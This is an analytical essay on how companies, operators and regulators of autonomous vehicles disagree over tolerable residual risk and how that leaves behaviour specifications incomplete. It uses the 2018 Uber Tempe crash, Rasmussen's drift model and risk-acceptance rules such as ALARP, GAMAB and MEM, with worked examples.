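# How managers, operators and regulators of autonomous systems disagree over tolerable residual risk, and what this does to the specification of behaviour

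## The three layers and the meaning of residual risk

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without direct human control. Driverless taxis, delivery drones and automated trains are autonomous or nearly so. Designers can add sensors, managers can restrict where and when the machine runs, and authorities can inspect or forbid it, but any system that runs still carries some chance of injury. Engineers call this the residual risk, and somebody has to decide how much of it to tolerate before the system enters service.

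The parties to that decision want different things. Companies that build and run autonomous systems need a product that works well enough to sell. The people who supervise the machines, ride in them or cross the road in front of them could be injured. Regulators answer to the public, and often to a government that also wants new industry. In their report *Closing the gaps*, the system safety specialists Burton and McDermid (2023) name this disagreement as one reason why engineers cannot state completely what safe behaviour is, with automated driving as their main example.

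### Harm, risk and residual risk

The vocabulary comes from an earlier study, *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021). It defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. Harm can be indirect, for example through pollution, but purely economic loss does not count. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after designers and operators have put their risk-reduction measures in place. These measures may be design changes, such as a second sensor, or operating procedures, such as a rule against driving in fog.

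Engineers usually grade severity in words, from "minor" (a single minor injury) up to "catastrophic" (several deaths or serious injuries), and prefer to put a number on likelihood, such as the probability of failure per hour of operation. McDermid and colleagues call the acceptability of the resulting risk "a social construct". In civil aviation, for instance, catastrophic events may occur no more than once in every billion flying hours. People had to agree on that figure because no measurement of an aircraft could yield it. A rule or number like this, used to judge residual risk, is called an acceptance criterion.

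Doing nothing also carries risk, so people acting in good faith can reach different conclusions when they compare the risks. Human error contributes to far more fatal accidents on British roads than vehicle defects do. A company that expects its cars to crash less often than human drivers can therefore argue that caution will lead to more deaths, while an authority that doubts this expectation can argue that caution will prevent deaths.

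A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why it matters whose tolerance of risk is at issue. A test car of Uber Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dual carriageway. *Safety, complexity and automated driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) recounts the crash from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report. The car's software classified the pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded its prediction of the pedestrian's path and started again. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, it identified a collision that it could not avoid. It did not brake, because its designers had suppressed braking in this situation to prevent needless braking after false detections. They relied instead on the safety driver, whose job is to take over when the automation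 fails, but she was looking at her phone. The car also had a factory-installed emergency braking system, which was switched off so that it would not conflict with the software under test.

The suppressed braking left a residual risk. The design implies that the test organisation tolerated this risk in exchange for fewer needless stops, with a human as backup. The pedestrian bore the same risk and had no say in it. McDermid and colleagues list the crash as a case of risk transference, in which risk passes to other people who may not know about it. In Tempe it passed to the pedestrian and the safety driver. The state of Arizona had its own reason to tolerate the tests, because it wanted to promote automated driving. McDermid and colleagues judge, with hindsight, that this aim conflicted with safety. Calling the car's residual risk "tolerable" means little without saying for whom, because tolerable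 risk is residual risk that a stated party is prepared to accept under stated conditions.

### Who sits in each layer

Safety researchers use a framework of three layers to sort these parties. It comes from a University of York study commissioned by Engineering X, a collaboration between the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. John McDermid, Simon Burton, Philip Garnett and Rob Weaver built it from a stakeholder workshop, a questionnaire and case studies of accidents in aviation, road transport, healthcare and other fields. They wanted to explain failures caused by interactions between the parts of a system, or between the system and its surroundings, rather than by any single faulty part.

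The regulation and governance layer consists of legislatures, ministries, licensing authorities and standards committees. They work through direct regulation, national and international standards, and "soft law", meaning rules that an industry adopts voluntarily. The four authors write that, in doing so, governments and authorities represent what society expects about the acceptable level of residual risk. This assumes that society's expectations are definite enough to represent, but elsewhere in the study the authors count differences in how people perceive risk, within and between societies, among the greatest obstacles to agreeing on any level of safety.

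The management and operations layer consists of the organisations that coordinate design, supply, operation and maintenance. For automated driving, these are vehicle manufacturers, sensor and software suppliers, and the companies that run or service the vehicles. People in this layer trade safety against cost, delivery dates and liability, often across company boundaries.

The technical and human factors layer contains the machine, the engineers' design and safety analysis, and the tasks of everyone who uses, supervises or encounters the system. McDermid and colleagues include people who never chose to take part, so the pedestrian in Tempe belonged to this layer, as did the braking software.

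The layers descend from a model by Jens Rasmussen, who began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous process plants at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Accident records led his group from the machine to its human operators, from the operators to their managers, and at last to the law. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, draws six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, management, staff, and work, which is where people act on the hazardous process. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down through the levels, while logs, incident reports and reviews travel back up. Nobody can apply a rule exactly as it arrives from above. Authorities turn a statute into rules for a kind of workplace, and a company then turns those rules into instructions for its own equipment, adding local detail each time. At the top, safety competes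 with employment and the balance of trade, and legislation is where a society makes its priorities among such goals explicit. (Rasmussen's better-known account of commercial pressure, under which practice drifts towards the edge of safety, comes from the same paper.)

The York framework compresses the six levels into three and adds technical detail at the bottom. Roughly, it merges government with regulators, company with management, and staff with work. Disputes between a company and a regulator are easy to see because the two sit in different layers, but the framework obscures disputes between companies that share the management and operations layer. For example, a manufacturer that will answer for every crash may want narrow limits on where its vehicles drive, while the company that runs them loses money on each vehicle that stands idle in the rain. McDermid and colleagues do record that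 such systems have "no single owner", because different legal persons own or answer for different parts, but the layer does not separate those owners' goals.

The word "operator" is similarly ambiguous. Burton and McDermid use it for a company when they want "the operators of the vehicle" to set up a monitoring scheme with manufacturers, and for a person when they discuss whether an operator can notice and override a faulty manoeuvre in time. In the Tempe case, Uber operated the car, but the accident investigators used "the operator" for the woman behind the wheel, and named her inattention as the most probable cause. The company and the person belong to different layers and carry different risks, since the company can lose money and reputation, while the person can be hurt or take the blame. "Fleet operator" is a clearer name for the organisation that runs the systems in service, and "safety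 driver" for the person supervising a test vehicle.

The framework is currently a tool for description, as its designers acknowledge. They expected it to develop first into a way to analyse a system before it goes into operation, and much later into one that could generate parts of a safety argument. It can show where the parties to a disagreement stand, but it cannot predict who will win or measure how far apart they are.

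### Three kinds of uncertainty

Burton and McDermid connect the layers to a theory of what engineers do not know, which separates specification, technical and assurance uncertainty. The Tempe car can illustrate each kind.

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the acceptance criteria and the definition of safe behaviour are right and complete. For example, it may be unclear how sure the software must be before it brakes hard, or how many needless stops are acceptable for each one that saves a life. The doubt extends to every reasonably foreseeable situation in the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, hours) the system is designed for. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes systems with narrow domains, such as motorway systems limited to certain stretches of road and certain weather, with no overtaking, and urban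 systems that may not leave a closely mapped area. Each limit reduces the number of situations that somebody has to specify, but it also makes the product less useful, so a cautious party and a commercial one can disagree about how wide the domain should be.

Technical uncertainty is unpredictability in how the components perform. Sensors degrade in bad weather, and programs trained on data can respond differently to inputs that look alike. In an example from *Mind the Gaps*, a perception system assigns an 83 per cent probability to a pedestrian being in one part of a video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, it assigns the same object a 26 per cent probability of being a person and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign. The shifting labels in Tempe were a fault of this kind.

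Assurance uncertainty concerns the argument that the system is safe. Engineers set out that argument in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed justification for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles, requires manufacturers who follow it to produce one. A safety case for the Tempe tests would have had to show that safety drivers stay attentive through long uneventful hours, but the investigators found Uber's oversight of its drivers ineffective.

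The three kinds of uncertainty affect one another. Imprecise measurement of a component weakens the argument built on it, and an ill-chosen acceptance criterion weakens the argument at the top, because proving that a car meets the wrong target shows little about its safety. They still need different remedies. More testing can reduce technical and assurance uncertainty, but it cannot determine what the target should be. Burton and McDermid suggest a rough way to tell them apart once vehicles are in service. If accidents exceed the target at only one manufacturer, a regulator might work with that firm to reduce assurance uncertainty. If all makes are affected equally, the regulator might conclude that the specification is at fault and revise the rules.

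Much specification uncertainty comes from the open road, where nobody can list every situation in advance. Burton and McDermid write that it may also stem from "competing objectives and stakeholder-specific definitions of tolerable residual risk" among the companies and authorities in the framework's two upper layers. On this view, a specification may stay unfinished even where the engineering is understood, because the people entitled to complete it disagree.

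The claim is plausible, but Burton and McDermid support it with no case, measurement or citation, and nothing else in *Closing the gaps* tests it. The closest evidence is the earlier analysis of the Tempe crash, in which Burton and colleagues name the conflict between accommodating business and regulating it as one of the factors behind the state's loss of control. Because they applied their own framework to a single crash after the fact, the analysis can show that their account fits, but not that a settled criterion would have produced a different specification.

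The sentence also mentions only the two upper layers, although safety drivers, passengers and pedestrians have their own views on what risk they will bear. Disagreement need not leave a specification vague. A strong regulator can impose a figure that the industry thinks absurd, or a company can choose one that no authority has examined, and engineers will then have a definite figure to build to. Doubt about whether that figure is right still counts as specification uncertainty under Burton and McDermid's definition, but it is a different problem from having no figure.

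### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton and colleagues define the semantic gap as the gap between a system's intended and specified functionality. It opens when the implicit and ambiguous intentions for the system are more diverse than its explicit specification. For example, people may intend that a car not hit pedestrians, but the specification has to define how the car recognises a pedestrian in an image, how it predicts where that person will walk, and when it must swerve or stop.

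They trace the gap to three causes. The first is that the environment is complex and unpredictable. A city street has road users of every size, speed and habit, and it changes over time, partly because people adapt to automated cars. The second is that the system itself is complex and unpredictable. With machine learning, a program can learn from examples what no engineer can spell out, but engineers must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. The third is that decisions are transferred from people to the machine. Human drivers interpret situations, make ethical judgements and have a sense of what the law requires, and nobody has to put these into words. Without a human driver, the specification must cover what the car should do in every situation, including those in which no fully safe option exists.

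An unsettled acceptance criterion widens the gap, as emergency braking shows. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call an automatic emergency brake safe if it prevents accidents in prescribed situations "at least up to some tolerable quantity". The definition leaves that quantity open, which matters because hard braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm. If the software brakes on weak evidence, it will stop for shadows and endanger those behind, but waiting for strong evidence means it will sometimes stop too late. Engineers can estimate both error rates for any given threshold, but they cannot derive from those estimates which mixture of errors to prefer. If the fleet operator and the regulator prefer different mixtures, the intention behind the brake contains two thresholds, and the software can run on only one. Intentions are then more diverse than the specification, which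 is how *Mind the Gaps* defines the problem.

Gaps in the specification also make it harder to decide how much risk to tolerate. Rueß and Burton argue that semantic gaps lead to inadequate acceptance criteria and weaken confidence that a safety case reflects the real safety of the system. McDermid and colleagues describe effects in both directions: competing sets of objectives make safe behaviour ambiguous, and the ambiguity leaves engineers without a target for acceptable risk, or even a clear idea of what should count as a failure. So no party can wait for a complete specification before settling how much risk to tolerate, or settle the tolerable risk once and expect the specification to follow from it.

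In practice, people start at some point in the circle and work onward. Each party's goals shape the acceptance criterion it favours. Evidence from tests and service then has to show whether a system meets the criterion, but it may be too thin to persuade someone who started from a different one. Someone with the authority to decide still accepts or refuses the residual risk. Engineers turn what was accepted into a behaviour specification, the explicit statement of what the system shall do, with its limits, priorities and parameters. When an incident shows that one of the parties no longer tolerates the result, the specification comes up for revision and the parties return to their goals.

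## How commercial, operational and regulatory goals change the risk that is accepted

A party's goals can change the risk it accepts even if nobody there compares levels of risk. In September and October 2017, for example, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group went from two people in each test car to one. It later told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash, that this was an operational decision that let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had simplified the second person's job of noting unusual events enough for the driver to do it too. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports both reasons, and neither concerns the likelihood of a crash. But the change removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or told the driver to put her phone down, so Uber accepted more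 risk as a by-product of running more cars.

### What each party can see

People tend to count the costs that reach them. Delay shows up in a company's budget, whereas a safeguard that nobody happened to need that week leaves no trace. For a fleet of automated test cars, the goals and blind spots look roughly like this:

| Party | Goal | Cost it sees | Cost it tends to miss | Direction of its push |
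|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | A working product before the money runs out | Delay, spending, rivals getting ahead | Protection lost through many small savings | More cars and more miles, sooner |
| Fleet operator | Cars in service at a low cost per mile | Idle cars, wages, needless stops | Lapses that end without a crash | Fewer staff per car, wider operating conditions |
| Safety driver | Getting through the shift | Boredom, tiredness, reprimands | The rare failure of a machine that nearly always copes | Less watching |
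| Regulator | Preventing harm that it would have to answer for | Crashes by vehicles it allowed | Crashes by human drivers that a delayed system might have prevented | Tighter limits, more reporting |
| Government seeking investment | Jobs and a new industry | Companies that go to another state | Risk to road users whom nobody consulted | Few conditions on entry |

The regulator is the only party here that usually pushes towards caution, but its rules can still encourage risk. California requires companies to report each year how often their automation disengages, that is, hands control back to the driver or has it taken away. The NTSB cites a criticism by the researchers Koopman and Osyk that a developer can improve this figure by setting the software to stay engaged for longer, which runs the car closer to the limit of what it can handle. Setting it to disengage early is safer but makes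 the developer look worse in the statistics.

The same state can also hold the last two roles in the table. A governor may be trying to attract companies while the transport department, which works for the governor, is supposed to check them.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen explained how such pressures combine. He observed that no instruction settles everything about a job, so people choose when to do things, by what method and with how much care, and they try variations as conditions change. He compared these small variations to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. On their own they would have no overall direction, but they take place in a space with three boundaries.

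An organisation operates within three boundaries. It cannot cover its costs if it crosses the boundary of economic failure, and its staff cannot keep up if it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload. If it crosses the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the work goes wrong, which may result in an accident if the failure cannot be reversed.

Management pushes the work away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do the same job. Both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary, because cheaper and easier methods often leave out some checking or spare capacity. The way people work also varies at random, and the two pressures favour variations in that direction, so practice can gradually reach the boundary without anyone intending it.

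People might stop before the limit of safe operation if they could see it, but the usual way of protecting a hazardous process hides it. Engineers give such a process several independent defences so that one can fail without causing harm, which also means that dropping one causes no immediate harm. People notice the saving at once but not the lost protection, which is why Rasmussen expected defences to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

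How far one person can safely go depends on how much safety margin other people have already used. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry took too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port where the berth required a different docking procedure, and they were pressing the crew for time. Each group was trying to save money or time in its own department, and none could see the combined effect. On this view, preventing the mistake that triggered the accident would have achieved little, because some other ordinary variation would have triggered it later.

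Rasmussen considered three ways to resist the drift. An organisation can widen the margin between normal work and loss of control, but people tend to adapt and use up the margin. If widening it also makes loss of control more abrupt, they may end up less safe than before. An organisation can also run safety campaigns, which counter the pressure for efficiency for as long as they continue. The third way, which he thought most promising, is to identify the boundaries explicitly, make them visible to workers and let workers practise near them.

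Rasmussen's map of shipping accidents extends the idea of pressure to the authorities, although the diagram of the model shows only managers and staff under pressure. When the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, competition neutralised the insurers and national administrations that should have upheld standards. Shipowners also had influence over the classification societies, which certify ships. A government competing for an industry's business is in a similar position to a company competing for customers.

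The model has no units, so a manager cannot use it to measure how far a given fleet is from the boundary or to determine which of two savings is harmless. It does give a reason to expect movement in one direction, and to expect that the people involved will not notice it.

### Risk that passes to someone else

Drift can explain why an organisation runs more risk than it intended, but the people harmed may be outside the organisation. McDermid and colleagues cover this under risk transference, which their framework lists as a consequence of complexity. In the framework, consequences come between the causes of complexity, such as rapid technological change, and the failure of the whole system.

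A company can transfer risk to others without the contract and payment that insurance involves. If it makes its cars less ready to brake, it gets a smoother ride and fewer complaints, while the added risk of a collision falls mostly on people in the road. The company bears all the consequences of needless stops but only some of the consequences of collisions, so its managers can compare the two honestly and still accept more risk than a pedestrian would.

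A company can shift responsibility to someone without shifting the risk to them. For example, it can make a safety driver responsible for preventing collisions, but if she fails, the pedestrian is still the one injured.

Rules can transfer risk as well. Burton and colleagues found an example in the plan to allow automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane, on British motorways. On a "smart" motorway, a red X above a lane tells drivers to leave it. The regulations for lane keeping, as they stood in 2021, did not mention such signs and did not require the vehicles to be able to change lanes. Together, the two sets of rules made it possible for a car to continue under a red X, and it was unclear who would be liable. This outcome could arise without anyone favouring it, and the risk would fall on whoever was in the closed lane.

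### The Tempe crash, layer by layer

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact, and classified her as a vehicle. For the next three seconds, her classification from the lidar, a laser sensor, alternated between "vehicle" and "other". The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane, so under either label it did not predict that she would enter the car's path. At 2.6 seconds the label changed to "bicycle", with the same result. At 1.5 seconds she was again classified as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it had reclassified her as a bicycle, fully in the lane, and it was too late to steer around her.

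Uber's software did not account for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they saw them routinely. This gap looks more like unfinished work than a trade-off against another goal. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will have such gaps, but criticised Uber for not having enough other safeguards against them.

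Braking was one layer of protection. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, or an equally abrupt onset of braking. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and waited for the driver to take over. It did not alert her to this. After that second it braked up to its limit if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

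The delay was meant to prevent needless braking after false alarms, which was partly a safety goal. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The count does not show how many followed needless braking, but the company had seen its cars involved in rear-end collisions, and it had not seen one kill a pedestrian until the Tempe crash.

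The NTSB conceded that a momentary delay may be reasonable in a system under development. But it concluded that not braking when braking could only soften an unavoidable impact had increased the risk of testing on public roads, a risk that fell on anyone in front of the car.

The car's factory-installed emergency braking could have provided another layer of protection. Volvo, which built the car, had enabled Uber to set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. The choice again left people outside the car to bear the added risk. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in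 the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and ran both together. These changes resolved a real technical conflict, but the companies could have made them before March 2018 if they had been willing to take the time.

That left the safety driver as the main safeguard. The NTSB found that removing the second person had taken away a backup and also increased her workload, because she now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. On the night of the crash she was instead streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same section of road without incident.

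She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her, and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, so her distraction clearly mattered. But it also cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. She had learned from each earlier lapse that inattention was harmless, which illustrates the hidden boundary in Rasmussen's model.

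Each of Uber's test cars had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also the safety manager, so the person who ran the test fleet also had to judge whether it was safe to run. A manager in that position has much more reason to notice an idle car than to look for drivers' lapses, even though those lapses put the drivers and other road users at risk.

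Arizona required very little of companies testing autonomous vehicles. A 2015 governor's order required somebody inside or outside the vehicle to direct its movement if necessary, but developers did not have to apply before they tested. A further order on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, required companies that tested with nobody on board to send the transport department a written statement that their vehicles met a few basic requirements. The department had no process for verifying this. Uber sent no statement because companies that kept a person in the car did not have to. The state's rules and Uber's braking software therefore both relied on the person in the driver's seat paying attention.

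The federal government did not make up for this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no safety standard for automated driving. It invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require one or evaluate those it received. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California. In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car that a computer drives under a person's supervision does not fit clearly into either category, so each level of government could assume that the other was overseeing it.

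### Competing goals or lack of understanding

Burton and colleagues read these events as one causal chain through all three layers. In the top layer, they argue, the conflict between accommodating business and regulating it, rapid technological change and officials' poor understanding of the risks together led to "inappropriate deployment decisions". In the middle layer, market pressure and immature engineering processes combined with the transfer of responsibility to "an inadequately trained and supervised operator". On this reading, the failures of the software and the safety driver were emergent, meaning that they arose at least partly from interactions within the wider system.

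The NTSB's findings strongly support the charge of poor supervision. They give weaker support to the charge of poor training, because the NTSB ruled out the driver's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash, and she had completed a three-week course, although Uber did later add more training on distraction. It is reasonable to infer market pressure from Uber's wish to run more cars, but one would expect the same wish in any development programme.

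The conflict between business and regulation is harder to establish. Arizona's rules were light compared with California's, which required a permit, specialised training for drivers and earlier testing under controlled conditions. But the NTSB attributed no motive to Arizona, and Burton and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the responsible people did not understand the system well enough. Expert advice would help officials who had misjudged the risk, but it would do much less for officials who understood the risk and wanted the investment anyway.

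Arizona's conduct after the crash gives some support to the view that its goals affected the risk it accepted. The governor suspended Uber's testing within eight days. In October 2018 he ordered the creation of an institute to advance automated vehicle technology and help develop policy recommendations. Yet in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had, although the state must have known of the danger by then. However, officials may have sincerely believed that Uber was at fault rather than the rules.

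### What accidents can and cannot prove

Investigators start from a crash and work back to the choices that led to it, so they do not examine companies that made the same choices and had no crash. The Tempe crash therefore cannot show how often a company can remove the second operator without anyone dying, or whether Uber had drifted further than its competitors. Rasmussen's main examples, Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, have the same weakness because they are all disasters.

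Hindsight also distorts explanations of accidents. Rasmussen pointed out that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one. It is also easy to blame managers for saving money, because almost every organisation has done so somewhere. His model is especially open to this objection because an accident can be taken to show that the organisation had drifted to the boundary, while an organisation that has had no accident may still be drifting towards it. Unless somebody locates the boundary beforehand, neither outcome can count against the model.

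A defender of the model can reply by pointing to what Uber knew before the crash in March 2018. It had caught drivers using their phones, was training them to expect jaywalkers that the software did not expect, and had switched off the factory braking and removed the second person from the car. It was possible to see before the crash that each of these facts left the car with less protection, although only hindsight shows which of them would matter on a particular night. This reply shows that the company had weakened its defences, but not that commercial pressure was the reason in every case. The stated reason for switching off the factory braking was technical.

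A fairer test would look at organisations that resisted the same pressure. Fortune (2019) provides a little evidence of this kind, reporting that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, kept two people in their test cars. If so, competition did not force Uber's decision. But the comparison does not show why Cruise kept the second person or whether doing so made its cars safer.

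Pennsylvania is a similar case. The NTSB found that by 2019 all six developers testing there used two people per car, although the state's permit scheme was voluntary. The scheme called for a second person only above 25 mph, and even then it accepted extra training for a single driver instead. But Pennsylvania published its guidance in July 2018, and the officials who wrote it said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them. Uber was also among the companies with permits. The use of two people may therefore reflect what the industry learned from the crash more than an ability to resist pressure without such a crash. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules had made testing safer.

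Uber also became more cautious. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months and resumed with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and notified a supervisor. The company set up a separate safety department and made its operational safety team independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also abolished the one-second delay in braking and reported no increase in false alarms, though this is little evidence of what would happen at 45 mph. Uber evidently found these precautions acceptable once a death had shown the harm of going without them, even though they made its testing much slower and smaller, which it had been trying to avoid.

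Over longer periods, some industries have improved safety more than the model might suggest. McDermid and colleagues report that good management and governance have brought accident and fatality rates down in some domains and kept them falling, even though companies there also have costs to cut. This is consistent with Rasmussen's view. He credited the high level of industrial safety in his time to persistent efforts to build a safety culture, and thought such efforts work only as long as they continue to counter the pressure for efficiency.

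## Rules for judging a risk tolerable, and why they disagree

A party that has to defend the risk it accepts usually appeals to a rule. Several rules are older than automated driving. Railway engineers in France and Germany devised some, and British courts and safety regulators developed another. Recent law on automated vehicles has added more. The same vehicles can be tolerable under one rule and intolerable under another, because the rules set different standards and may also measure risk differently, for example as deaths per hour of driving or deaths per resident.

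Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis in a city of one million people. Each car drives for 20 hours a day, so the fleet drives for 7.3 million hours a year. If crashes involving these cars cause two deaths per ten million hours of driving, an average of 1.46 people die each year. Spread evenly over the city, this is a yearly risk of about 1.5 in a million for each resident. In practice nobody could know the rate so exactly, but assuming that everyone does makes it easier to see where the rules themselves differ.

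### As low as reasonably practicable

British employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers turn into the rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its meaning in 1949, in Edwards v National Coal Board, a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Put as a formula, the employer must adopt a measure unless

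C > k × V × D

where C is the yearly cost of the measure, D is the number of deaths it would prevent each year, V is the value placed on preventing one death, and k is a factor above one that stands for "grossly".

Suppose an extra sensor would prevent 0.4 deaths a year across a fleet of 1,000 cars, and the company values each prevented death at £2 million. The benefit is then £800,000 a year. If the sensor costs £1,000 per car per year, the total is £1 million, which the company could hardly call grossly disproportionate. At £20,000 per car, the cost is 25 times the benefit, and the company could probably refuse to fit the sensor. Between these figures, the answer depends on k, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. No single value of k applies everywhere.

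The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, added numerical limits. It first set out its approach for nuclear power stations in February 1988, in response to a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into a new reactor. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the approach to other hazards and divides risk into three regions. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, requires action "almost irrespective of cost" in the top region, a specific demonstration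 that the risk is ALARP in the middle region, and mainly good, up-to-date practice in the lowest.

At about 1.5 in a million, the robotaxi fleet falls just inside the middle region. The company may run it, but must keep looking for reasonable ways to make it safer. If the fleet had 680 identical cars instead of 1,000, the average risk per resident would drop below one in a million, even though each car would be just as dangerous.

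HSE calls these limits guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. It says the upper limits rarely matter in practice, because they were set with the hardest activities to control in mind and most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. HSE expects companies to start by following authoritative good practice, whatever their risk estimates show. ALARP therefore suits a regulator that wants steady improvement and has inspectors who can judge what is practicable. It is less convenient for a developer that wants to know in advance when its car will be safe enough, especially in a young industry with little settled practice to follow.

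### At least as good as what it replaces

French railway engineers used a simpler comparison, *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "at least as good overall"). The European railway standard EN 50126 described this rule in 1999 as requiring a new transport system to have a total risk no greater than that of an equivalent existing one. Because the rule compares total risk, a new train can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

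Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport ministry had convened, proposed a stricter version of GAMAB for cars in 2017. It said authorities should license automated systems only if these promise a "positive balance of risks", meaning that they cause less harm than human drivers. GAMAB would also accept equal harm. If the balance is positive, the commission argued, technically unavoidable residual risks do not count against introducing the technology.

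For human drivers, NHTSA estimated roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024, which at 30 mph is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The robotaxis' rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is 44 per cent lower, so they pass both rules. Such comparisons suit developers because every death caused by human drivers strengthens the case for deployment.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In Great Britain, the Department for Transport recorded about five deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2023, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph, so the same fleet would be more dangerous than the drivers it replaced. The result also depends on speed. If city traffic averages 15 mph and deaths per mile stay the same, the American figure falls to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the fleet fails there as well. Deaths per mile would not stay exactly the same, because the national average includes fast rural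 roads, so a better comparison would use data from similar streets.

A lower rate also does not guarantee fewer deaths, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and a robotaxi driving empty between fares replaces no human driving. The fleet reduces deaths in the city only if at least 56 per cent of its hours replace hours of human driving at the American rate. An analyst who applies GAMAB or positive risk balance by comparing only rates, not total deaths, can miss this.

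### Minimum endogenous mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, is a German rule that EN 50126 also describes. It starts from the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die, which in developed countries is children between 5 and 15. The standard puts this background rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year and holds that a new transport system should not increase it significantly. Analysts usually assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and give each system an equal share:

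2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The average resident's risk from the robotaxis is about a seventh of this limit, so the fleet passes on that measure, but a frequent passenger's risk may exceed the limit. If passengers account for a fifth of the deaths, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the cars always carry one passenger, someone who rides for 500 hours a year has a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the limit. Since MEM is meant to protect the individual, the passenger's figure is arguably the right one to use.

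Both numbers in the formula are open to dispute. Child mortality in western Europe has fallen well below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so an updated limit would be tighter. It is also unclear what counts as one system. A fleet of about 6,850 of these cars would reach the limit for the average resident, but if seven companies ran 1,000 cars each, every company could count its fleet as a separate system and pass. MEM suits the operator of a small fleet in a large city. It also benefits nearby residents by limiting the risk to them, however many deaths human drivers cause.

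### The European figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour

Engineers often prefer a fixed target, and the best-known one for automated driving is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. It appears in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The fleet would cause 0.73 deaths a year at that rate. It actually causes twice as many, so it misses the target.

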